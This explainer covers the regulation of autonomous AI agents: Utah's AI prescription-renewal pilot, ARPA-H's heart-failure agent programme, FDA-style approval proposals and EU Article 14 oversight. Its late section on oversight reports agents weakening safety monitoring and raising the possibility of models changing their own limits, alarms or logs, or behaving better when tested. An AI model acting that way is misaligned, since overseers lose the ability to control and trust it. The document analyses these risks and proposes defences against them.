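Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend or adjust particular state rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, gave the company 12 months. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice, or parts of its telehealth rules, against the agent's renewals while Doctronic kept to the terms. Either the office or Doctronic could end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

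The agreement waived no federal law, and the state did not endorse the product. Clinicians reviewed the plan before launch, but the pilot's main purpose was to collect evidence that a device maker would normally have to produce before approval. Doctronic did submit a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. Both of the company's founders were among the study's authors, and the study tested how the AI handled new complaints rather than how it renewed prescriptions.

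*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, all for chronic conditions, including blood-pressure drugs, antidepressants and contraceptives. The agent cannot start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The exclusion of injectables rules out insulin.

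### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has no refills left. She verifies her identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of her pill bottle. The agent matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.

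Otherwise the agent asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or refers her to a physician.

The patient or the pharmacist can override the agent at this stage. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

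### Three phases of physician review

Under the original agreement, physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they would review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. This is an improvement because, with a single total of 250, an agent could have qualified for independence on blood-pressure pills and antihistamines, then started renewing blood thinners that physicians had hardly seen it handle.

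Monthly sampling in the third phase is a weak way to find rare mistakes. Suppose the agent makes one harmful error in every 1,000 renewals, and patients request 10,000. If physicians review 10 per cent of those at random, the chance that all ten errors escape the sample is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or about one in three. If they review 5 per cent, the chance is 60 per cent. Doctronic also plans to have a second language model check every conversation, and patients and pharmacists may report problems, so sampling is not the only protection. But an error that the agent, the second model and the patient all overlook could continue for a long time.

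Even if none of 250 patients suffered serious harm in the first phase, the risk of such harm could still be as high as 1.2 per cent by the 3/n rule. Physicians were also there to stop the agent's mistakes, so the absence of harm could be due to them as well as the agent. To judge the agent alone, the state has to look at what the physicians corrected.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports figures that the state published in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal 97 per cent of the time. The physicians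 thought 31 per cent of the referrals were overly cautious.

The table converts these percentages into outcomes for every 1,000 requests.

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information; second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Renew | Neither accepted it on the information available | 22 |
| Refer | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
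| Refer | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

Most people who ask for a renewal should get one, so a high rate of agreement is easy to achieve. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed, a program that approved every request without asking any questions would have matched the first physician in 742 cases out of 1,000. Doctronic's agent matched in 848. The agent's value lies in spotting the requests that shouldn't simply be renewed. Physicians had reservations about 258 requests, and the agent had referred 193 (75 per cent) of them. The figure rises to 90 per cent if only the cases that neither physician accepted count as misses.

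The second figure is probably too high, because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the agent. This step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second review of the 655 agreed renewals might have found some that should not have gone through. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, State of Utah officials said that clinicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but the physicians disagreed with each other in a tenth of cases, so their judgment is an imprecise standard.

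Agreement is also an imperfect test because the physician judges each case on the information that the agent gathered. If the agent never asks about fainting, or misreads the answer, the physician may make the same mistake and approve the renewal. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

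The office seemed in no hurry to make the agent less cautious. "In the long term, reducing overcaution without compromising safety would improve patient access," it wrote, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. An unnecessary referral can leave a patient without a blood-pressure drug while waiting for a physician. This is somewhat like an insulin pump stopping for a false alarm, though the patient waiting for the blood-pressure drug has more time.

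### Why doctors objected

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

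The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also complained that the board members had acted outside a public meeting. The point about physician approval was sound for the first phase, but it did not address the later phases, in which the agent would send a prescription before any physician saw it. Those phases are the reason for running the pilot. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

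The most specific criticism concerned missing medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it may not show that a patient's kidneys are failing or that a hospital stopped the drug last week. The office conceded in its May memorandum that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. But it pointed out that many ordinary refills are issued with no more information than this. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill from their own records. About 22 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so requiring a full record could exclude the people who would benefit most. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records, or offer a free telehealth appointment, without making either compulsory.

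A gap in the agent's questions would affect every patient with the same problem, much as one software fault affects every pump of a given model. Hurried doctors also make mistakes, but they don't all overlook the same things, so the comparison with ordinary practice is fair only up to a point.

The memorandum also shows that the drug list was less conservative than its exclusions suggest. The list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the office proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results before the agent could renew the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, or the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since taken flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, off the list.

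In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety, and warned of automation bias among the clinicians who review the agent's recommendations. Such bias could affect the 91 per cent figure, because a physician who sees a recommendation to renew may look less hard for reasons to refuse. The state could test for this by having some physicians decide before they see the agent's answer.

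Supporters of the pilot argue that delay is dangerous too. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Even if both numbers are right, the agent can help only patients whose prescription for a drug on the list has expired. Showing that the pilot improves adherence would require evidence that its users miss fewer doses than similar people who renew in the usual way.

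### Who is liable for a bad renewal

Under the agreement, patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies that arise from its work. But the company stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves.

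The physician's accountability is less clear. A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, and the office says this makes someone accountable for each order. But in the original agreement, the licensing division also promised not to discipline a physician who served only as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. That physician could still be sued for malpractice, but without the threat of discipline, the name on the prescription is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who is on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract was murky about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget.

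The *Riegel* ruling blocks many lawsuits over devices with premarket approval, but it would not help Doctronic unless the FDA gave its agent that approval. Injured patients may therefore find it easier to sue over an AI prescription renewal than over a 670G insulin pump.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah expanded AI prescribing before Doctronic's agent had left its first phase. In September 2026, the company Nolla Health launched a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not had them before. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes by itself for 500 more, and physicians review those prescriptions afterwards. After that, physicians review a sample.

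A new prescription is a bigger decision than a renewal, but the state has limited the possible harm by letting the system choose only from preapproved treatments that go on the skin. The system must also turn away anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. For this kind of pilot to advance, the office requires the system to agree with physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and never ignore a rule that should have stopped it. Doctronic's agent, at 91 per cent, would not have met the agreement requirement, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

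Makers of insulin pumps also gave their devices more authority in stages, but the FDA reviewed trial results before each step. In Utah, the office has taken on new uses while the first pilot is still producing early data, and it mentioned about 40 more proposals in its presentation to the medical board. This step is easy to defend because acne cream carries little risk, but it would be harder to defend for blood thinners, where a wrong prescription is more dangerous.

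### ADVOCATE and the heart-failure agent

ADVOCATE, a research programme funded by the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), aims to produce the first AI agent that the FDA authorises to manage patients' care. The agent would follow people with heart failure between appointments, using their health records and wearable monitors. ARPA-H's call for proposals listed writing and changing prescriptions among the agent's tasks.

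Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, chose a single disease partly for legal reasons. He said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure. An FDA authorisation covers a specific intended use. Doctronic's agent handles drugs for dozens of conditions, so a trial showing it was safe for all of them would have to be very large.

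In September 2026 ARPA-H announced the teams:

| Task | Team | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing agent | Atman Health | Voice conversation built on a clinical decision engine |
| Patient-facing agent | Tempus AI | Extends an existing patient app with continuous monitoring |
| Patient-facing agent | Updoc | Language model whose proposed actions must pass a set of clinical rules |
| Supervisory agent | Stanford University | Checks the other agents' recommendations in three stages |
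| Use in health systems | Duke University | Tests the agents in five health systems and at rural sites |
| Use in health systems | Kaiser Permanente | Deploys them across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate technical performance and clinical outcomes. Utah's first results came from the company's own physicians and had no such check. Kaiser also plans to run the agents in "shadow mode", where nobody acts on their recommendations, and then conduct randomised trials. A trial could show whether patients do better with the agent, which can't be inferred from its agreement with doctors.

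The programme has a budget of $62.7 million over four years, with up to $33.7 million in the first. ARPA-H originally planned to drop the weaker teams after a year. Teams building the patient-facing agents must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, so by around autumn 2028. This is a short timetable for a new type of product. SEDASYS, which automated much less, took more than five years to go from application to approval.

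The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, supported better access to heart care but told reporters that autonomous AI without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety".

### A language model on top of fixed rules

Language models are good at conversation, but they can give different answers to the same question, and nobody can list in advance everything they might say. Two of the ADVOCATE teams deal with this by separating the conversation from the clinical decision. Atman Health's award, *Safety-First Autonomous Cardiovascular Care*, describes a hybrid of "deterministic" (always giving the same output for the same input) and "agentic" parts. The language model talks to the patient and chooses which questions to ask, while an underlying engine based on clinical evidence makes the clinical decisions. Updoc's clinicians write rules, and the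 software checks every action the model proposes against them before carrying it out.

Suppose the model proposes doubling the dose of a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. A rule might forbid any increase if the patient's pulse is below 55 or the patient has felt faint in the past week. If the pulse is 52, the software blocks the change, whatever rationale accompanies it. The dose limits on an insulin pump provide the same kind of protection. FDA reviewers can also read the rules and test them one at a time.

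The weak point is the information that reaches the rules. If the patient says "I came over a bit funny on the stairs" and the language model records no fainting, the check for fainting passes. The decision engine has worked correctly on a wrong input, just as a pump's controller does when its glucose sensor reads too high. Measuring pulse with a wearable monitor avoids this error, but many important symptoms have no sensor. A test comparable to the FDA's accuracy requirements for glucose sensors would measure how often the model records a patient's account incorrectly and how often that error would change the treatment.

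### An AI that supervises other AIs

Warraich expects the supervisory agent to be harder to build than the heart-failure agent. The supervisory agent is meant to work for any disease and to detect unsafe recommendations and unfamiliar situations in real time. Stanford's design starts with a lightweight filter for unusual cases, then applies rules, and finally uses a more compute-intensive AI auditor that researches the case and gives reasons a person can inspect.

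The stages matter because unsafe recommendations should be rare. Suppose the agents make 10,000 recommendations a day, ten of them unsafe, and a one-stage supervisor catches 95 per cent of the unsafe ones while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Each day it would catch nine or ten unsafe recommendations and raise about 100 false alarms. Clinicians checking every alarm might soon start dismissing them, as pump users do with false blockage alarms. A careful final stage can remove many of the false alarms, but if it receives only the cases that the earlier stages pass on, it cannot catch an unsafe recommendation that the earlier stages missed.

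A supervisor's independence also depends on where it gets its information. If it reads the same faulty summary of the conversation as the first agent, both may reach the same wrong conclusion. It would do better with the original recording and the readings from the patient's monitors.

### Where the FDA stands

Doctronic's executives regard their agent as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The state senator who sponsored the law behind the pilot used the phrase "doctor, not device", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. But the FDA regulates devices, which can include software. The executives would not say, when asked, whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled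 that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

That leaves the legal question open. Discussing the acne pilot with ASCO AI in Oncology, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether the system was a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began.

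Since 2016, federal law has excluded from the definition of a device some decision-support software that advises health professionals who can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026, but the requirement for a professional is in the statute. Doctronic's agent comes closest to fitting the exclusion in its first phase, when a physician approves each renewal. From the second phase on, it sends prescriptions to pharmacies before a physician has seen them, so it is hard to describe the agent as advising a professional.

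Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to administer the drug. H.R. 238, a bill introduced in the House in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as such a practitioner if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Utah's agreement might meet the state condition while it lasts, but Doctronic would still need the FDA's permission. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have proposed licensing AI medical services. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, supports some form of licensing, with standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

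Updates are a harder problem for an AI agent than for a pump, because developers may want to change the model often. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes each change it intends to make, how it will test it, and its benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new review. A plan for a heart-failure agent might cover retraining the speech recognition on more accents and set a minimum accuracy for each new version. Adding a new disease would change the intended use and should need a separate review.

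Utah's agreement is looser. The director of the office can approve amendments in writing, and the phases are measured in patients or prescriptions, not software versions. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it too cautious. A less cautious agent is in effect a new controller, so the old one's agreement rates are weak evidence about it. Mello has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool faced at first. Sending each substantially changed version back through the first phase, even for a few hundred cases, would reduce the risk.

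The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year, so the ADVOCATE teams have had to start without it. The agency will advise them throughout the programme. Rick Abramson, who directs its Digital Health Center of Excellence, said in ARPA-H's announcement that the work would be critical as the FDA considers continuous monitoring of autonomous clinical AI.

### A pump's decision and an agent's decision

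The table compares one decision by the MiniMed 670G insulin pump with one by Doctronic's agent.

| | 670G in Auto Mode | Doctronic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensor glucose, fingerstick results, insulin already given | Patient's answers, photograph of the label, pharmacy records |
| Possible actions | Raise, lower or stop background insulin | Renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refer to a physician |
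| Time to the next decision | Five minutes | Up to 90 days, if the patient returns |
| Who can stop it | The user, at any time; the pump itself, if it detects a fault | A physician, in the first phase; the pharmacist; the patient |

Unlike the pump, the agent cannot change a dose, but its inputs are much harder to check. Engineers can measure a glucose sensor's error against a blood test, but a patient may forget a symptom, describe it vaguely or hide it to get the drug.

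The largest difference is in feedback. Over the 90 days covered by one renewal, the pump would make about 26,000 decisions, each of which could partly correct the one before. Doctronic's agent may never receive word that a patient became ill after a renewal. It has no loop in the engineering sense unless the patient comes back and reports what happened. However, the slow pace gives people time to act. A pharmacist can question a renewal before the patient takes any of the pills, while nobody can intercept an insulin dose between the pump's decision and its delivery.

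The heart-failure agent would be closer to a true closed-loop device, because home monitors could show how the patient responds to a new dose. It would also have more authority than the first automated insulin pumps, which could only withhold insulin. Warraich said it should be able to increase a medication, for example. The body may take days or weeks to respond to such a change, so the agent would need limits on how soon it could make another, like the waiting times built into SEDASYS.

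The agent would also depend on the patient to deliver the treatment. Suppose someone's blood pressure stays high because they have stopped taking their tablets. An agent that sees only the readings may raise the dose. If the patient then resumes the tablets at the higher dose, their blood pressure could fall enough to make them faint. A leaking Omnipod insulin pump can mislead its controller in the same way. The agent can at least ask the patient about missed doses, and pharmacy records would show whether they had collected the drug.

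## Proposals to approve general AI systems as medical devices are approved

The heart-failure agent that ADVOCATE is funding needs the FDA's permission because it treats a disease. Most AI agents do other work, such as writing software or handling a company's accounts, and no agency has to approve them first. Researchers, officials and AI company leaders have proposed requiring approval for these agents too, with the FDA as the model. Some point to its drug reviews and others to its device reviews, but both require a company to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it.

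### A gate for models and a gate for uses

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop set out a detailed version of this proposal in *Safe before sale* (2023), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The paper draws on interviews with 20 experts and covers foundation models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. Stein and Dunlop compared these models with class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk class, and concluded that the models were at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous.

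Under the proposal, a developer would notify a regulator before a large training run and document the data it used. Outside auditors would test the finished model, and a small group of people might try it under supervision, much as patients do in a clinical trial. Just before wide release, the developer would submit all the evidence and the regulator would decide whether to approve the model. Risky uses would need a second approval. For example, a company that wanted to use an approved model to allocate doctors' time according to patients' symptoms would have to study how well that worked and satisfy the health regulator. After release, companies would report harmful incidents and near misses, and could be forced to restrict or withdraw a model.

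The main attraction of requiring approval before sale is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about the model. Stein and Dunlop accepted that many of the dangers had no agreed tests. They proposed starting with disclosure and exploratory evidence, then setting firm thresholds as standards developed. But until those thresholds existed, a regulator would have little basis for refusing a model.

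*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, took no position on whether to create a new agency and called an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor". The institute thought the FDA's methods fit best with particular uses of AI, because safety and effectiveness can be measured there. It thought listing every harm a base model might cause could be impossible, and saw more promise for these models in financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. It wanted at least mandatory documentation for them.

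The AI Now Institute also argued that AI policy concentrates on harm and rarely asks for proof of benefit. Defenders of a risky product can then assert that it is useful without showing it. In the DANISH trial, defibrillators reduced arrhythmic deaths without significantly reducing deaths overall. Similarly, software that screens job applicants could pass every safety test and still choose no better than the method it replaced. The applicants would not be its customers, and unlike patients, who usually have a doctor who can refuse to use a bad device, they would have nobody to refuse it for them.

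The two institutes also disagree about whether mandatory industry fees should help fund the regulator. Stein and Dunlop wanted such fees, while the AI Now Institute warned that they give companies leverage over the FDA, which negotiates with the companies about how it will use the money.

They disagree about where to put the gate partly because they have different risks in mind. A model's ability to break into computers, unlike the quality of an agent's advice on heart failure, doesn't depend on the use, and by the time a regulator reviews one application, thousands of others may contain the same model. Hacking is also easier to test than most dangers. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a model either exploits a given software flaw or fails to, whereas tests of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon are more disputed. The most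 workable arrangement seems to be a gate for models that covers a few testable dangers, with separate approval for consequential uses.

### Calls for approval in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said White House officials were considering a process in which AI models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order the president signed in June did not require such a process.

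In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called for FDA-style approval (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* proposed a law that would require independent safety testing before AI systems are used or deployed, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Testing before use would matter for agents, because a developer can give an agent important work inside its own company without ever selling the agent.

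### What approval takes for granted

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) makes a careful case for caution. Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation. The paper defines approval regulation as a process in which a regulator makes a company run tests, then uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. It lists conditions that make this work for drugs and devices, several of which are weak or missing for the most advanced AI.

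The first is an identifiable product. A 670G insulin pump is the same product in every patient, so the FDA can combine results from different patients. A customer can retrain an AI model on new data or give it access to other programs, and either change can alter the risks. Regulators would have to decide which changes create a new product, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about another.

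Approval also assumes that regulators know roughly what to look for. Drugs often damage the liver, for example, and doctors know how to measure that damage and what it leads to. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the known dangers of general AI, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which covered only scenarios the testers could imagine and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

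An endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures, is similarly hard to choose. Insulin trials can use time in range or HbA1c. A general agent has no equivalent, so each use needs its own measure, and the amount of testing grows with the number of uses. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than one task in 1,000 ends in serious harm takes about 3,000 tasks with no serious harm at all. For an agent with 200 uses, that makes

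200 × 3,000 = 600,000 tasks

and a substantial change to the model would weaken the evidence from all of them. Software can run tests much faster than hospitals can recruit patients, so the total is less of an obstacle than it looks. The harder work is deciding what counts as serious harm in each use and making the tests resemble real work.

An approval requirement would also be hard to enforce, because someone could steal a rejected model and run it, whereas a rejected drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. Developers might move to countries with looser rules. But training the largest models takes so much computing power that regulators could probably detect it.

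Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval, noting that the FDA's powers took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government act only against drugs already on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and made proof of effectiveness mandatory in 1962. Lighter rules for AI, such as incident reporting, could likewise produce the knowledge that approval needs. They acknowledge the main weakness in this argument, which is that a regulator cannot learn from a first disaster if it is unrecoverable.

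### Delay, cost and political pressure

An FDA review can take months, or years in the case of SEDASYS, and an AI developer may want to replace its model sooner. Just Security reports that a draft of the June order allowed 90 days for reviewing a model before release, and that the president postponed signing it over worries about competition with China. The final version allowed 30 days, which may be enough to run tests that are already prepared but is too short to see how an agent performs over months of ordinary work. If developers can describe changes in advance, a predetermined change control plan could spare them a new review for every update, as it does for device makers.

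Approval could also favour the largest companies. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, Hinton put the cost of convincing the FDA that a drug is safe at about $1 billion and said AI companies should face at least a similar requirement. Few start-ups could afford that. Stein and Dunlop suggested lighter requirements for small companies with few users. This would help if the risk depended mainly on the number of users, but a small company with a model that is good at hacking would still be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval may be easier to enforce when a few large companies dominate an industry. A rule that drives out small competitors might therefore harm the market but make the regulator's job easier.

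In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) objects on libertarian grounds, expecting an AI approval agency to be captured by the industry or used to punish companies that the government dislikes. Londoño considers the second danger especially serious for a product that generates speech. An approval law would also have to settle whether approved companies are protected from lawsuits, as *Riegel* largely protects the makers of devices with premarket approval.

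### Widening permission in stages

Regulators could widen an agent's permissions as evidence accumulates, much as the FDA did with insulin pumps, instead of ruling once on everything the agent might do. They would first need a way to measure an agent's authority. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading this authority from the software that connects a language model to its tools, without running the agent.

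| Attribute | Least autonomy | Middle | Most autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Walled off from the machine it runs on | Open access to that machine and the internet |
| Exchanges between agents | Fixed in advance | Flexible but finite | No set end |
| Human involvement | Consulted at every step | Consulted about when to stop | Never consulted |
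| Records | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | None |

Three researchers used the scale to grade ten applications built with AutoGen, a free toolkit for making agents. Eight could run any code, and seven received the top autonomy grade for human involvement because their agents never consult the user. The sample is small, and the researchers often disagreed when grading actions. The method shows only what an agent is set up to do, so it cannot replace tests of how the agent behaves.

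Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. At first the agent might only flag suspicious invoices and hold them for a person to check. If it built a good record, it could pay known suppliers up to $500, and later larger sums. Insulin pumps gained authority in the same order, starting with the action less likely to cause serious harm. Each step would also have a narrow use and a measurable endpoint, such as the number of wrong payments per 10,000.

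Stages work only if the agent can't exceed its limits. An agent that can run any code can do much more than the actions on its list, so the bank or separate payment software has to enforce a $500 limit. Regulators would also have to insist on the follow-up evidence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved by the FDA in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Neither of the two studies meant to decide whether SEDASYS could operate without an anaesthesia professional on site was finished. Companies would have a stronger reason to produce the evidence if their permission expired without it.

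### Article 14 and oversight at machine speed

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. The high-risk group includes systems used in hiring, lending, policing and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, a company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
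- stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

The measures must suit the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary training and authority.

None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The duties were due to apply to most of them in August 2026, but a new regulation postponed this to 2 December 2027. Others, mainly systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, have until August 2028. Mills notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the oversight duty itself is unchanged. Raposo, who considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the reform mostly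 delayed them.

A person cannot meet the duty by approving everything a fast agent does. Suppose an agent takes an action every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. The person can check only one in 15. If software refers only one action in 100 to the person, checking those 18 takes nine minutes of each hour. But then safety depends on how well the software chooses which actions to refer, and on whether the person still checks carefully after a month in which nearly all of them were fine.

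Article 14 does not require approval of each action, so an arrangement like the one for defibrillators could satisfy it. People would set the limits in advance, software would enforce them, and somebody could stop the agent. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) call this kind of enforcement "action control" in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Ordinary access control limits which data a system may read, while action control also limits which tools it may use and what it may do with them, at the moment it acts. A pump's dose limits work the same way, however fast the controller runs.

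A stop button helps less when an action finishes before anyone can react. An agent can send a payment or delete a database in well under a second, and some of these actions cannot be reversed. The remedy is to make the agent wait. Defibrillators act without approval because a delay of minutes would kill the patient. This is the strongest medical argument for removing the person, but it does not apply to much of the work that companies give to agents. A supplier's payment, for example, can usually wait an hour.

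The default when nobody answers also matters. In AutoGen, a developer can set an agent to ask for human input after every step but continue after a delay if no reply comes. The proposed phone app for cancelling defibrillator shocks had the same default, which was justified because an unconscious patient cannot reply. An office agent has no such justification for taking irreversible actions without a reply.

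Under Article 14, EU regulators could ask for test results showing that the overseer is an adequate safeguard, as the FDA does for devices. A company could introduce faults during realistic work and record how many the overseer catches in time.

### When a system can affect its own oversight

The protections in a closed-loop device depend on the controller being unable to change them, an assumption so basic that regulators rarely had to state it. An insulin controller can send the pump a dose command, but it has no command for raising its own dose limit, silencing an alarm or rewriting the log. An AI agent with broad access to a company's computers may be able to do all three, because its limits, alarms and logs are software. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

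Medical devices can hide problems too. A self-adjusting ventilator, for example, can mask failing lungs, but its controller does so in a fixed way that engineers can predict and allow for. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so it may weaken the monitoring in a way nobody thought to test.

Regulators had to plan for dishonest companies, as the Guidant case showed. But inspections, reporting duties and prosecution are aimed at people, and they help little with testing a product that behaves differently when it is being watched. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and worse in actual use. If that happened, even 600,000 clean test results could be misleading. The 3/n rule works only if the tests are a fair sample of later use, so it would fail here much as it fails for deliberate attacks on pacemakers.

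Companies can reduce the problem by running the monitoring on separate computers that the agent has no permission to change, and by stopping the agent from working automatically as soon as it tries to change them. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings for signs that it behaves differently outside tests, although it is uncertain how much these methods reveal about large models. Keeping the monitoring separate is hardest at AI companies, where agents write much of the software and may be asked to repair the monitoring system.

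### What the law requires now

According to the Future of Life Institute, no US federal law requires developers to evaluate an AI system's risks before releasing it. Laws on particular activities still apply, so an agent that meets the legal definition of a medical device needs the FDA's permission. But an agent does not have to pass a general test before a company lets it move money or run a power station's software.

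According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government early access to their models but does not require it. The order is also explicitly not intended to create mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that it still built part of what a mandatory system would need by directing the National Security Agency to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for review. But a developer that is reckless or changes its mind can ignore a voluntary system.

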